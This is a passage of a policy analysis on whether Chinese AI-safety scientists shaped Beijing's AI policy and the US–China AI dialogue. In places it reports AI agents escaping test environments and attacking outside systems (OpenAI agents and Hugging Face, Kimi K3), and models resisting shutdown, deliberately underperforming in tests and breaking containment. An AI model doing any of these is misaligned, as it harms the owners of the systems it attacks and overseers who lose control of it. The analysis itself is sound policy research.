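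The institute's clearest route to Chinese officials is the World Internet Conference, the Beijing-based organisation that also published Zhang's optimistic interview. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the organisation's study of how to build a global system for AI safety. Most of the writing group came from Zeng's institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the academy's university. The contributors included staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the model developer MiniMax and the website of *People's Daily*, so people from the state and industry could comment before publication.

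The study covers major global risks from AI but frames them in terms that Chinese diplomats can use. It calls for governance centred on the United Nations and equal access to AI for all countries. It criticises countries that use export controls to gain a strategic advantage, a complaint that Beijing often makes about Washington. As evidence that the dangers are growing, Zeng's group reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60 percent of these concerned matters such as digital security, privacy and transparency, and the rise may partly reflect more reporting. The study gives officials good reasons to regulate AI, but most of them have little to do with the extinction risk that Zeng described to the Security Council.

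## Has Chinese policy changed because of them?

The scientists' statements have probably changed Chinese policy a little, mostly in how officials describe the danger. Since 2024 the internet regulator has published warnings about AI copying itself and seeking power, two subjects on the scientists' Beijing list. China's leaders also talk more often about keeping AI under human control. The scientists may have contributed to both changes, but officials had other reasons to take up these subjects, especially in 2026, and they haven't adopted most of the measures the scientists wanted.

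### A test of influence

Officials rarely reveal whose advice they followed, and two texts about the same danger will look alike even if their authors never met. To tell influence from coincidence, we can ask four questions about an official text:

- Order: did it come after the scientists' text, with enough time for officials to use it?
- Wording: does it share unusual phrases or ideas with the scientists' text, beyond the terms anybody writing about AI would use?
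- People: did any of the signatories work on it?
- Rival causes: did officials have another reason to write the same thing?

It is plausible that the endorsements influenced a policy if they came before it, the two share wording, and the same people were involved in both. It is less plausible if there is another strong explanation for the policy. This test can't prove anything, because outsiders don't see the drafts.

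Yao and other scientists released the Shanghai statement on the evening of 25 July 2025. The next day, the World AI Conference in the same city issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan that includes risk assessments, emergency response and investment in safety research (English text in Geopolitechs 2025). The statement isn't the plan's source, because officials can't have written a 13-point plan overnight.

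Xue chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, which include a rule about human control, but the first international warning he is known to have signed came two years later. He therefore seems to have influenced policy as a government adviser rather than through the statements. Leaders who use similar words today may be repeating the norms, not the statements.

The table applies the test to the official texts and remarks that matter most.

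| | After the scientists' texts? | Unusual wording in common? | Signatories involved? | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Yes, six months after Beijing | Some | None known | China's wish to join international talks |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Yes | No | None known | DeepSeek's success |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Yes | Some | None known | The regulator was updating its own text |
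| Xi's remark, July 2026 | Yes | Little | Xue, indirectly | Diplomacy and American cyber models |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Yes | Unclear | None known | Runaway agents |

### The Politburo session of April 2025

Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI, doesn't appear to have signed any of the international documents. He isn't among the mainland Chinese names on the extinction statement, and he didn't co-write *Managing extreme AI risks*. Concordia AI's partial list of the Shanghai statement's signatories doesn't include him either. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement have too many signatures to rule him out completely. But he had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before July 2025, so an earlier signature is unlikely.

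Xi's remarks at the session don't suggest that the scientists influenced him. According to state media's summary, he called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Officials had used such terms for years, and Fu Ying's 2019 principles already included safety and controllability. He didn't mention the more distinctive ideas from the scientists' statements, such as red lines or a duty on developers to prove that their systems are safe.

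The leaders also had an obvious reason to want a lecture on AI that spring. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025 and shaken global financial markets. Within weeks its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi, according to Singer and colleagues.

Singer and his co-authors nevertheless saw a possible link. In June 2025 they wrote that a recent speech by Xi suggested that the experts behind CnAISDA "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking. The timing suggests they meant his remarks at the April session. If so, the evidence is thin, because none of those experts gave the lecture and the wording was familiar. The leaders may even have influenced the scientists instead. Zheng, who briefed the Politburo at the session, began to warn about loss of control only afterwards, and may have felt freer to discuss a danger the leaders had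 acknowledged.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's official classification of AI risks and the measures against them. It isn't binding, but regulators and companies use it as a guide, so the risks it lists have some official standing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has guided its development since the first version came out in September 2024.

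According to CNA, that version contained China's first explicit official scenario of humans losing control of AI in the future. It said nobody could rule out AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and then competing with humans for control. Replication and power seeking are two of the five red lines that scientists had agreed in Beijing six months earlier. *Managing extreme AI risks*, which Yao and Xue co-wrote and *Science* published that May, describes a system that acquires money and copies itself across servers.

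This is the best evidence that the scientists influenced policy. The scenario is much more specific than a general wish to keep AI controllable, and six months is long enough for officials to use an idea. The scientists had also presented the red lines directly to senior officials in Beijing.

But the ideas weren't unique to the scientists' texts. Foreign AI companies were already testing whether their models could copy themselves, and any Chinese expert who followed their work would have known about it. Self-awareness isn't on the Beijing list, and is closer to a Chinese debate about machine consciousness to which Zeng and Huang Tiejun have both contributed. The Framework may therefore have drawn on the wider discussion in China, in which the signatories are prominent, rather than on any particular statement.

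The political order to act on AI safety came from the Party's leadership, whose July 2024 decision called for a system to supervise it. Singer and his co-authors point out that the decision didn't specify which risks the system should address. It listed AI safety alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province then wrote in *People's Daily* that China should research the "safety and controllability" of general-purpose models.

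The leadership had therefore asked for AI safety but not for anything about AI that copies itself. People at a lower level, probably experts advising the regulator, added that part. None of the five main signatories is known to have been among them, but expert opinion can influence this kind of decision.

The second version, from September 2025, went further. It described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which the system would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, including "AI breaking loose".

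The reference to human survival is close to the Chinese wording of the Oxford statement. But the new scenario has less in common with the Shanghai statement, which the scientists had signed only two months earlier and which focused on AI that deceives its developers. The scenario's sudden leap is more like the warning Zheng gave that July about AI in charge of its own training. The simplest explanation for version 2.0 is that the regulator was building on the scenario it had published a year before. If the scientists influenced that first scenario, they share some of the credit for the second.

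Chinese authorities released the third version of the Framework on 14 September 2026. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it only generally, as an updated classification of risks with recommendations on technical safeguards and governance, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). His description doesn't reveal any wording that could have come from the scientists. Even if the text contains some, loss of control had already been in the Framework for two years, so version 3.0 can't show how the subject got there.

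Version 3.0 also came out when officials had a more urgent reason to worry. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments, evade safety limits and attack live outside systems. OpenAI's agents had done almost exactly this to Hugging Face in July. Researchers had also reported in August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

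### Xi's remark of July 2026

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. His presence was a sign that AI governance had become more important to the leadership, since the premier had spoken instead at the two previous conferences.

Xi's phrase long predates the occasion. The 2021 norms set the same requirement in nearly the same terms, and Premier Li told the 2025 conference that humans should always control AI. One signatory, Xue, is connected to the phrase through work on the norms, but almost any official could have used it. It also commits nobody to a particular limit, since people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it as quickly as possible can both say it.

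The attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't explain the remark. The conference opened on 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and three days before OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack. Xi's office must have prepared the speech earlier. The advanced hacking skills of American models were already well known, and China and the United States had agreed in May to hold talks on AI safety.

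The conference also gave Xi a diplomatic reason to talk about risks. During the event, China hosted the signing of an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. China wants to host the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, so it has to show that it takes the dangers seriously.

The conference's final text is more detailed than Xi's phrase. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has 15 points, and the first six cover innovation, industry, open source, data, energy and jobs. The seventh repeats the phrase about human control and the three systems Xi wanted in April 2025, for monitoring, warning and emergency response. In the eighth, the hosts describe possible threats to banks, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and ask the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence".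 This is the closest China's official texts have come to asking anyone to slow down, and the request was most relevant to American companies.

The tenth point has more in common with the scientists' work. It calls for countries to cooperate against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, and to set up global crisis-management mechanisms. The scientists had warned about almost the same groups in London three months earlier, and Zhang's institute had published the warning in Chinese in May. The timing and some of the wording are therefore consistent with influence. But Chinese diplomats have long grouped terrorism with extremism, and the hosts left out everything that made the London proposals distinctive, such as capability thresholds backed by law and early access for defenders.

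### How well do the rival causes fit?

The rival causes explain the texts of 2026 better than those of 2024.

Chinese fear of American cyber abilities is easy to document. In mid-September 2026, according to CNA, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. The eighth point of the Shanghai text reflects the same fear. But it can't explain much about the first Framework, because models were far worse at hacking in 2024, and a government that worries about foreign hackers has no particular reason to write about AI that becomes self-aware.

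The **runaway agents** of 2026 could explain Wang's warning and the timing of version 3.0, but not the policy on AI agents that three Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued in May. That was two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known case. The policy already listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and required developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour, and to recover from it. Officials were therefore already preparing for agents to misbehave, though they may have been thinking only of ordinary faults in software that acts on its own.

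Diplomatic ambition is the strongest alternative explanation for the first Framework. China launched its own initiative on global AI governance in October 2023 and, a few weeks later, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. It then needed a domestic text that covered the dangers other governments were discussing. The scientists could still have had some influence, because a ministry that wants to join international discussions needs people who understand them, and Xue, Zeng and Yao understood them better than most.

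The Party's long concern with control best explains the general language. China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess their systems, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. In these rules, control means state control over what people see. The scientists worry about AI escaping its developers, but the same word covers both concerns, so officials could adopt theirs without changing their vocabulary. The Party already wanted AI to be controllable, so it had less need for Yao to argue for that than for someone to explain how a computer program could stop being controllable.

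### Who gives the scientists credit?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, is the best-known analyst to credit them. His August 2024 essay, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traced the growing concern from China's elite scientists to its political leaders. The first Framework, which includes a scenario of AI competing with humans for control, came out the following month. The Framework counts in Sheehan's favour because he couldn't have adjusted his argument to fit it.

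Singer, Elmgren and Guest also credit the scientists, but with more reservations. They described the launch of CnAISDA as a significant victory for experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and as evidence that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a treaty. But they found that it had not yet led to substantial safety policies in China.

The main case on the other side is Kyle Chan's September 2026 essay, in which he argued that existential risk isn't central to Chinese policymaking. If he is right, the scientists haven't persuaded the leadership of their main point, whatever words appear in official documents. CNA similarly reported that month that officials think technical standards, regulation and state supervision can contain the risks. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about what the risks are but differ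 on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

Sheehan and Chan could both be right, since the language of Chinese policy can change faster than its priorities. In September 2026, for example, Beijing accepted the danger that the scientists described but rejected the slowdown that some of them support. When a reporter asked on 14 September about Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slower pace, Guo condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". State newspapers called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and a "Cold War playbook". A day later, Guo urged governments to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI doesn't get out of control.

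### What did the scientists ask for and not get?

If China adopted the signatories' specific demands, that would be stronger evidence of their influence than if it adopted their vocabulary, because the demands would cost companies money or slow them down. The table compares each of the main demands with the closest Chinese measure as of late 2026.

| What they asked for | Where they asked | Nearest Chinese measure |
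|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of frontier models | Oxford and Beijing statements | Compulsory assessments of public chatbots, mainly for political content |
| Independent audits for catastrophic risk | Oxford, Venice and Shanghai statements | Security assessments and outside testing, with no known duty to test for catastrophe |
| Reports to the government when a model passes a dangerous threshold | Shanghai statement | General support for sharing information about threats |
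| A third of AI research budgets for safety | Oxford and Beijing statements, *Managing extreme AI risks* | A call for investment in safety research, with no figure |
| Immediate shutdown of a system that crosses a red line | Oxford statement | Duty to improve ways of blocking AI agents that misbehave |
| Binding red lines | Beijing and Shanghai statements, red-lines call | A compulsory safety standard for AI agents, still a draft |
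| An international body to verify compliance | Venice and Shanghai statements | A new organisation in Shanghai, mainly to spread access to AI |
| A prohibition on superintelligence | Superintelligence statement | None |

The policy on agents comes closest to what the scientists wanted. A developer that can interrupt and block an agent has part of what it needs for the Oxford shutdown procedure. The draft standard matters even more because companies would have to comply with it. Tse expects it to be the world's first compulsory standard of its kind. But developers would apply these measures after an agent has misbehaved, and the scientists also wanted proof of safety before anyone releases a dangerous system.

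China could introduce registration and audits fairly easily if its leaders wanted them. The 2023 rules already require companies to assess public chatbots. Companies delayed launches for months that year while the regulator finished the rules, then released several major products after the rules took effect in August. The government can therefore hold back products, but it has used that power mainly to control information. That could change, since The Straits Times reported that officials were speeding up research on a broader AI law.

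The Action Plan of July 2025 is vaguer than the statement scientists made in Shanghai. The scientists wanted outside assessors to test a model before its release, and developers to tell the authorities if it could, for example, help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. The Action Plan also includes testing and information sharing, but it doesn't name any capability that would trigger a report or anyone who would have to make one. The two texts came out a day apart, so the difference shows that the official position was far from the scientists' at the time, not that officials watered down the Shanghai statement. Concordia AI also couldn't tell who would carry out the plan, since no government body was publicly responsible for it.

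The scientists had also wanted an international body that sets standards for verification and brings national safety authorities together. According to the Chair's Statement, the planned World AI Cooperation Organization is instead supposed to help developing countries catch up in AI. Its principles include respect for national sovereignty, which would make it awkward for the organisation to inspect laboratories. It might still develop safety work later, because its aims also include improving countries' capacity for governance.

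Chinese policy on superintelligence runs counter to the scientists' statements. Since early 2026 the government has promoted the use of AI in every industry as a new source of growth. It hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic's chief executive has advocated.

These gaps don't prove that Chinese leaders ignore their own scientists in particular. Most of the demands were addressed to every government, and no country has prohibited superintelligence or told its companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Some measures make sense only if other countries take part. But a country can register its own frontier models without waiting for others, and the scientists first asked for that in October 2023.

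### The US–China dialogue

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as the scientists had urged, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) in the *South China Morning Post*. Former American officials told the newspaper that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses, a different motive from the scientists'.

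He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade talks (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the meeting, which took place in the United States that month.

Xi and Donald Trump then made the dialogue official at their summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September. They agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading to readers who know the superintelligence statement, because Trump uses "super intelligence"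 to mean AI in general. China's foreign ministry kept its own term but said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The incident channel is the most useful part of the agreement. If AI agents from one country broke into important systems in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim might think the attack was deliberate. With a working hotline, the first country's government could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered the break-in. But the leaders left the details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end".

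In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what Beijing might want from the November round of US-China AI talks. It considered three subjects realistic. The two sides could agree on how to grade risks, including which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. They could also bring other countries into the discussion. Bessent described the American priorities as sharing the best ways to test advanced models before release and keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

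Much of this agenda would be familiar to the scientists. In Venice they called for governments to prepare together for emergencies and report incidents, and in Shanghai they called for testing before release. Their statements came before the agenda, and some of its ideas are theirs. However, another explanation is unusually strong here, because both governments had just watched American agents attack outside systems. The American side also raised testing before release, so Chinese scientists can't take all the credit for that idea.

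Xi and Trump discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi again spoke only in general terms, saying the two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, without the specific military promise.

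The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. There is no confirmation yet that it took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The scientists had demanded such requirements in Oxford three years earlier, but they were still only a suggestion for the agenda. Chan told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

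No signatory is known to take part in the official talks. The state broadcaster's account interviewed a main participant in unofficial US–China dialogues but didn't say that person was on the negotiating team. The official talks run through the trade negotiations, which Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary lead, while the expert committee Xue and Zeng sit on advises the science ministry. Xue could still advise He Lifeng privately as a State Council counsellor.

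## What do the signatures show about China's willingness to restrain AI?

The signatures show that several well-connected Chinese scientists would support some limits on AI. They are weak evidence that the Chinese government would accept any. In the United States, far more scientists signed the extinction statement, as did the heads of the leading laboratories, yet the US government opposes international regulation of AI.

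### The argument for a treaty

MIRI wants the United States and China to lead an international agreement against superintelligence. Its memo on China lists 13 items as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Eight are statements by Chinese officials and official bodies, or agreements that China joined. Four quote scholars, mostly Zeng, and one describes CnAISDA. Only one item, on Zeng's two letters of 2023, includes signatures on open letters.

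MIRI doesn't claim that Beijing has agreed to limit its own developers, and it became more careful between editions. In July 2026, it introduced Xi's speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". By October it only quoted his call for measures "to forestall loss of control", which a leader can want without thinking the danger likely.

Treaty advocates can use this material to argue that leading Chinese scientists fear a catastrophe, that Beijing listens to them, and that Beijing would therefore accept limits if other countries did. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes straight from citing Yao's view that AI is a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons to urging Xi and Trump to negotiate a "conditional AI safety treaty".

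The argument is easier to accept for some limits than for others. A hotline would cost Beijing very little, but the treaty that MIRI has drafted would cost a great deal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft includes these rules:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount.
- Training runs above 10²² operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
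- States must move any cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
- In an emergency, members may use targeted cyber or military force against a facility that is developing superintelligence.

### Do the scientists want limits?

The best evidence that Yao and Zeng are sincere is that they repeat their warnings in their own words at home. But a scientist can fear catastrophe and still oppose a slowdown, as Xue seems to. At the Hong Kong forum in December 2026, he said that AI had already begun to improve itself, but he favored continuously checking how models behave over slowing development, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

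He also cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, the Free Press Journal reported. These two views are hard to combine, because if nobody can foresee the crossing, the checks have to catch it as it happens, which could be too late for a system that can copy itself.

The signatories' views may also be unusual among Chinese AI researchers. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at China's top laboratories regard an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the newspaper that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because their models are more advanced.

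Even some experts who reject a slowdown accept narrower limits. Gao Wen said in Hong Kong that development was paramount, but he also said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those restrictions are close to some of the Beijing red lines. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace of AI, but he also called for compulsory reporting of incidents, as in civil aviation.

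A year earlier, Gong was in the Chinese delegation to an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the participants recommended that both countries jointly promote red lines for AI and set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control. Chinese experts therefore seem much more willing to forbid particular behaviours than to slow AI down, which is much more encouraging for supporters of red lines than for supporters of MIRI's treaty.

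### Does Beijing hear the same warning?

Western readers may misunderstand what Chinese leaders mean by AI safety. According to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the Communist Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and some of what the Chinese state calls safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. Chan argued in his *New York Times* essay that American safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries.

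In a September 2026 essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks from AI, including threats to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The essay didn't mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke in *AI armageddon looks different from China*. Chen and Zeng both warn about AI, but Chen, unlike Zeng, would probably be satisfied with a system that never spread unrest.

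In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI compared the official view of AI to attitudes towards electricity or the car. Officials who think this way can listen carefully to Yao and still conclude that ordinary regulation will be enough.

Western readers may undervalue the signatures. Logogram argues that intellectual leaders help to inspire and frame Chinese policy, so their public comments offer clues to what the government may do next. Matt Sheehan credited the scientists with influence in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, and official language has since moved further in their direction.

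In version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the standards committee TC260 wrote that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" towards improving itself, and that the speed and direction of this change might exceed human control. The passage, which MIRI quotes in its October edition, is much more specific than anything Xi has said. The committee also covered reports that AI systems had resisted shutdown, deliberately performed badly in tests and broken out of containment.

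In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

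These texts make it harder to argue that extinction is an unfamiliar subject in Beijing. They also make the signatures less useful as evidence. In 2023 the signatures were among the few clues to how the Party regarded the danger, but readers can now consult the Party's own journal.

### Would Beijing accept limits if others did?

The most serious objection is that Chinese leaders want the technology that a treaty would forbid. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the Party-state sees general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary". His evidence includes state-funded computing centres and research programmes. He also cites the chief executive of Alibaba, who called superintelligence the ultimate goal but doesn't speak for the state.

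Chinese leaders may also expect a treaty to keep their country in second place. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy told AFP that China worries others could use "security" to restrict its technological development. The US gave China another reason to worry in November 2026, when the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

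This objection is weaker than it looks because China could gain from a common cap on training. American companies have more chips, so the cap would hold them back more than their Chinese competitors. But MIRI's draft would leave existing applications in use, so American companies would probably keep some of their advantage, and Beijing would have to give up trying to overtake them.

China might also sign a treaty and fail to carry it out. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Chinese technology regulation, financial oversight and energy policy to show how enforcement can break down. There is already a small example in AI. Some Chinese companies signed international safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but none had fulfilled them by autumn 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

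In MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Barnett and Abeyta assume that the parties don't trust each other and make verification a central part of the agreement. If inspectors can see what the chips are doing, it matters much less whether Beijing is sincere. But Beijing must be willing to admit inspectors. In Venice and Shanghai, Yao and Xue called for verification, and their government hasn't offered anything similar.

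Nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept limits binding both China and the United States, because Washington hasn't proposed any. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

When Beijing rejected a slowdown that September, it was replying to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The essay also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, as Lim (2026) explained in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. Even a Chinese government ready for mutual limits would probably have disliked the essay, so the rejection is weaker evidence of Beijing's unwillingness to restrain AI than many headlines suggested.

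Restrictions by Beijing would also be ambiguous. In July 2026 there were reports that China might limit foreign access to its open-source models. Experts in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* couldn't tell whether the motive was fear of uncontrollable AI or fear of losing know-how to competitors.

### What did the American signatures predict?

A Chinese analyst who applied the treaty argument to the United States in June 2023 could reasonably have predicted that Washington would soon seek limits on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, as had dozens of leading researchers and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. No comparable group of Chinese company heads or politicians has signed anything similar.

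The prediction would have failed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 focused less on existential risk than the Oxford statement published the same week. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for American dominance of the technology. When journalists asked Trump in September 2026 about the laboratories' own calls for a slowdown, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". Two months later, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

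Part of the explanation is that the industry also told Washington the opposite. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, he told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". By November 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer and was warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. A government that hears both messages can act on whichever it prefers, and Chinese leaders also hear from companies that want to catch up.

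The signatures were a slightly better guide to what the signatories would do. In late 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei both said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. But this was more than three years after they signed, and their companies built far more powerful models in between.

Signatures may predict more in China than they did in the United States. Xue advises the cabinet, and academics have more regular channels to Chinese leaders than most American signatories have to the White House. The American government also changed hands in 2025, while Xi has stayed in power. The American experience can't settle the question, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that signatures predict more in China.

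MIRI's method has a weakness. Someone could compile a similar memo about the United States from the extinction statement, the Bletchley Declaration, the understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, and Trump's remark in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". Every quotation would be accurate, but the memo would give the wrong impression of American policy.

### A worked example

We can roughly estimate how much the signatures should change our minds, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose that before we hear about the signatures, we think there is a 30 percent chance that China is willing to accept limits on AI. Suppose also that scientists would sign such texts with 90 percent probability if China is willing and 60 percent if it isn't.

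Suppose there are 100 possible Chinas, of which 30 are willing to restrain AI and 70 are not. Scientists sign in 27 of the willing ones and 42 of the unwilling ones, or 69 in all. About 39 percent of those 69 are willing, so the signatures raise our estimate by nine points. They can't raise it much more because we would expect to see them in most unwilling Chinas too.

The estimated probability that China is willing to restrain AI depends on how much more likely the signatures are if it is willing than if it isn't. The table shows the estimate if signing is risky for the scientists and if officials encourage it, starting from 30 percent in both cases.

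| Assumption | Chance of signatures if China is willing | Chance if China is unwilling | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| An unwilling government punishes signing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 66% |
| Signing is equally costly either way | 0.45 | 0.3 | 39% |
| Officials encourage signing either way | 0.95 | 0.9 | 31% |

The risk of trouble for signing makes a signature stronger evidence that China is willing to restrain AI only if that risk is higher under an unwilling government than a willing one. If scientists face the same risk under either government, fewer sign, but each signature is no stronger as evidence. Official encouragement makes signatures nearly useless as evidence if both kinds of government would want their scientists to attend international meetings.

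China's actual situation seems to lie between those in the first and last rows. The five main figures have suffered little for signing, and a government that wants a seat in global talks benefits from having such people, whether or not it supports limits on AI. On these numbers, the signatures should raise our estimate by between one and nine points. A new Chinese signature on a call to slow down would now be stronger evidence, because Gao's remarks and the foreign ministry's have made signing such a call riskier.

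The five documents provide overlapping evidence, because the same few people signed most of them and four of the five main figures work at the same university. Once we know that Yao has signed one statement, we learn little more about the government from his signing another. Treating the documents as independent, each as strong as in the starting case, would wrongly raise the estimate from 30 to 76 percent.

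The starting figure also depends on what China would be agreeing to. We might reasonably start much higher than 30 percent for a duty to report incidents, and much lower for allowing inspectors into Chinese data centres.

### What are the signatures useful for?

The lists of signatories are a good guide to whom to talk to in China. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American researchers travelled there in the spring of 2026 to discuss loss of control before Trump's visit to Beijing. Such visitors need Chinese counterparts who already understand the subject and can discuss it openly with foreigners, and a signature is good evidence of both. The signatories could also take part in the joint risk assessments and academic collaboration that Wong (2026) recommends in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* Wong, a philosopher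 at the University of Hong Kong, argues from the two countries' shared interest in survival, so his case doesn't depend on how many Chinese scientists have signed.

But visitors who met only signatories would get a one-sided picture. Gao and Gong also advise on Chinese AI strategy and view slowing down differently. No signatory is known to take part in the official talks with Washington.

The statements also help negotiators find words both sides accept. Chinese and American experts have agreed on texts that use "red lines" and "loss of control", and Xi used the phrase "human control" with Trump in Shenzhen, according to Rediff. Bessent said the leaders' understanding on military decisions wouldn't affect the competition between the two countries, which probably made it easier to reach.

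Other words, such as "safety", are less reliable. Participants in the October 2025 dialogue noted that the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, and that the two countries use "safety" differently. They thought that compatible ways of testing models, which let testers compare results without first agreeing on what safety means, were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards.

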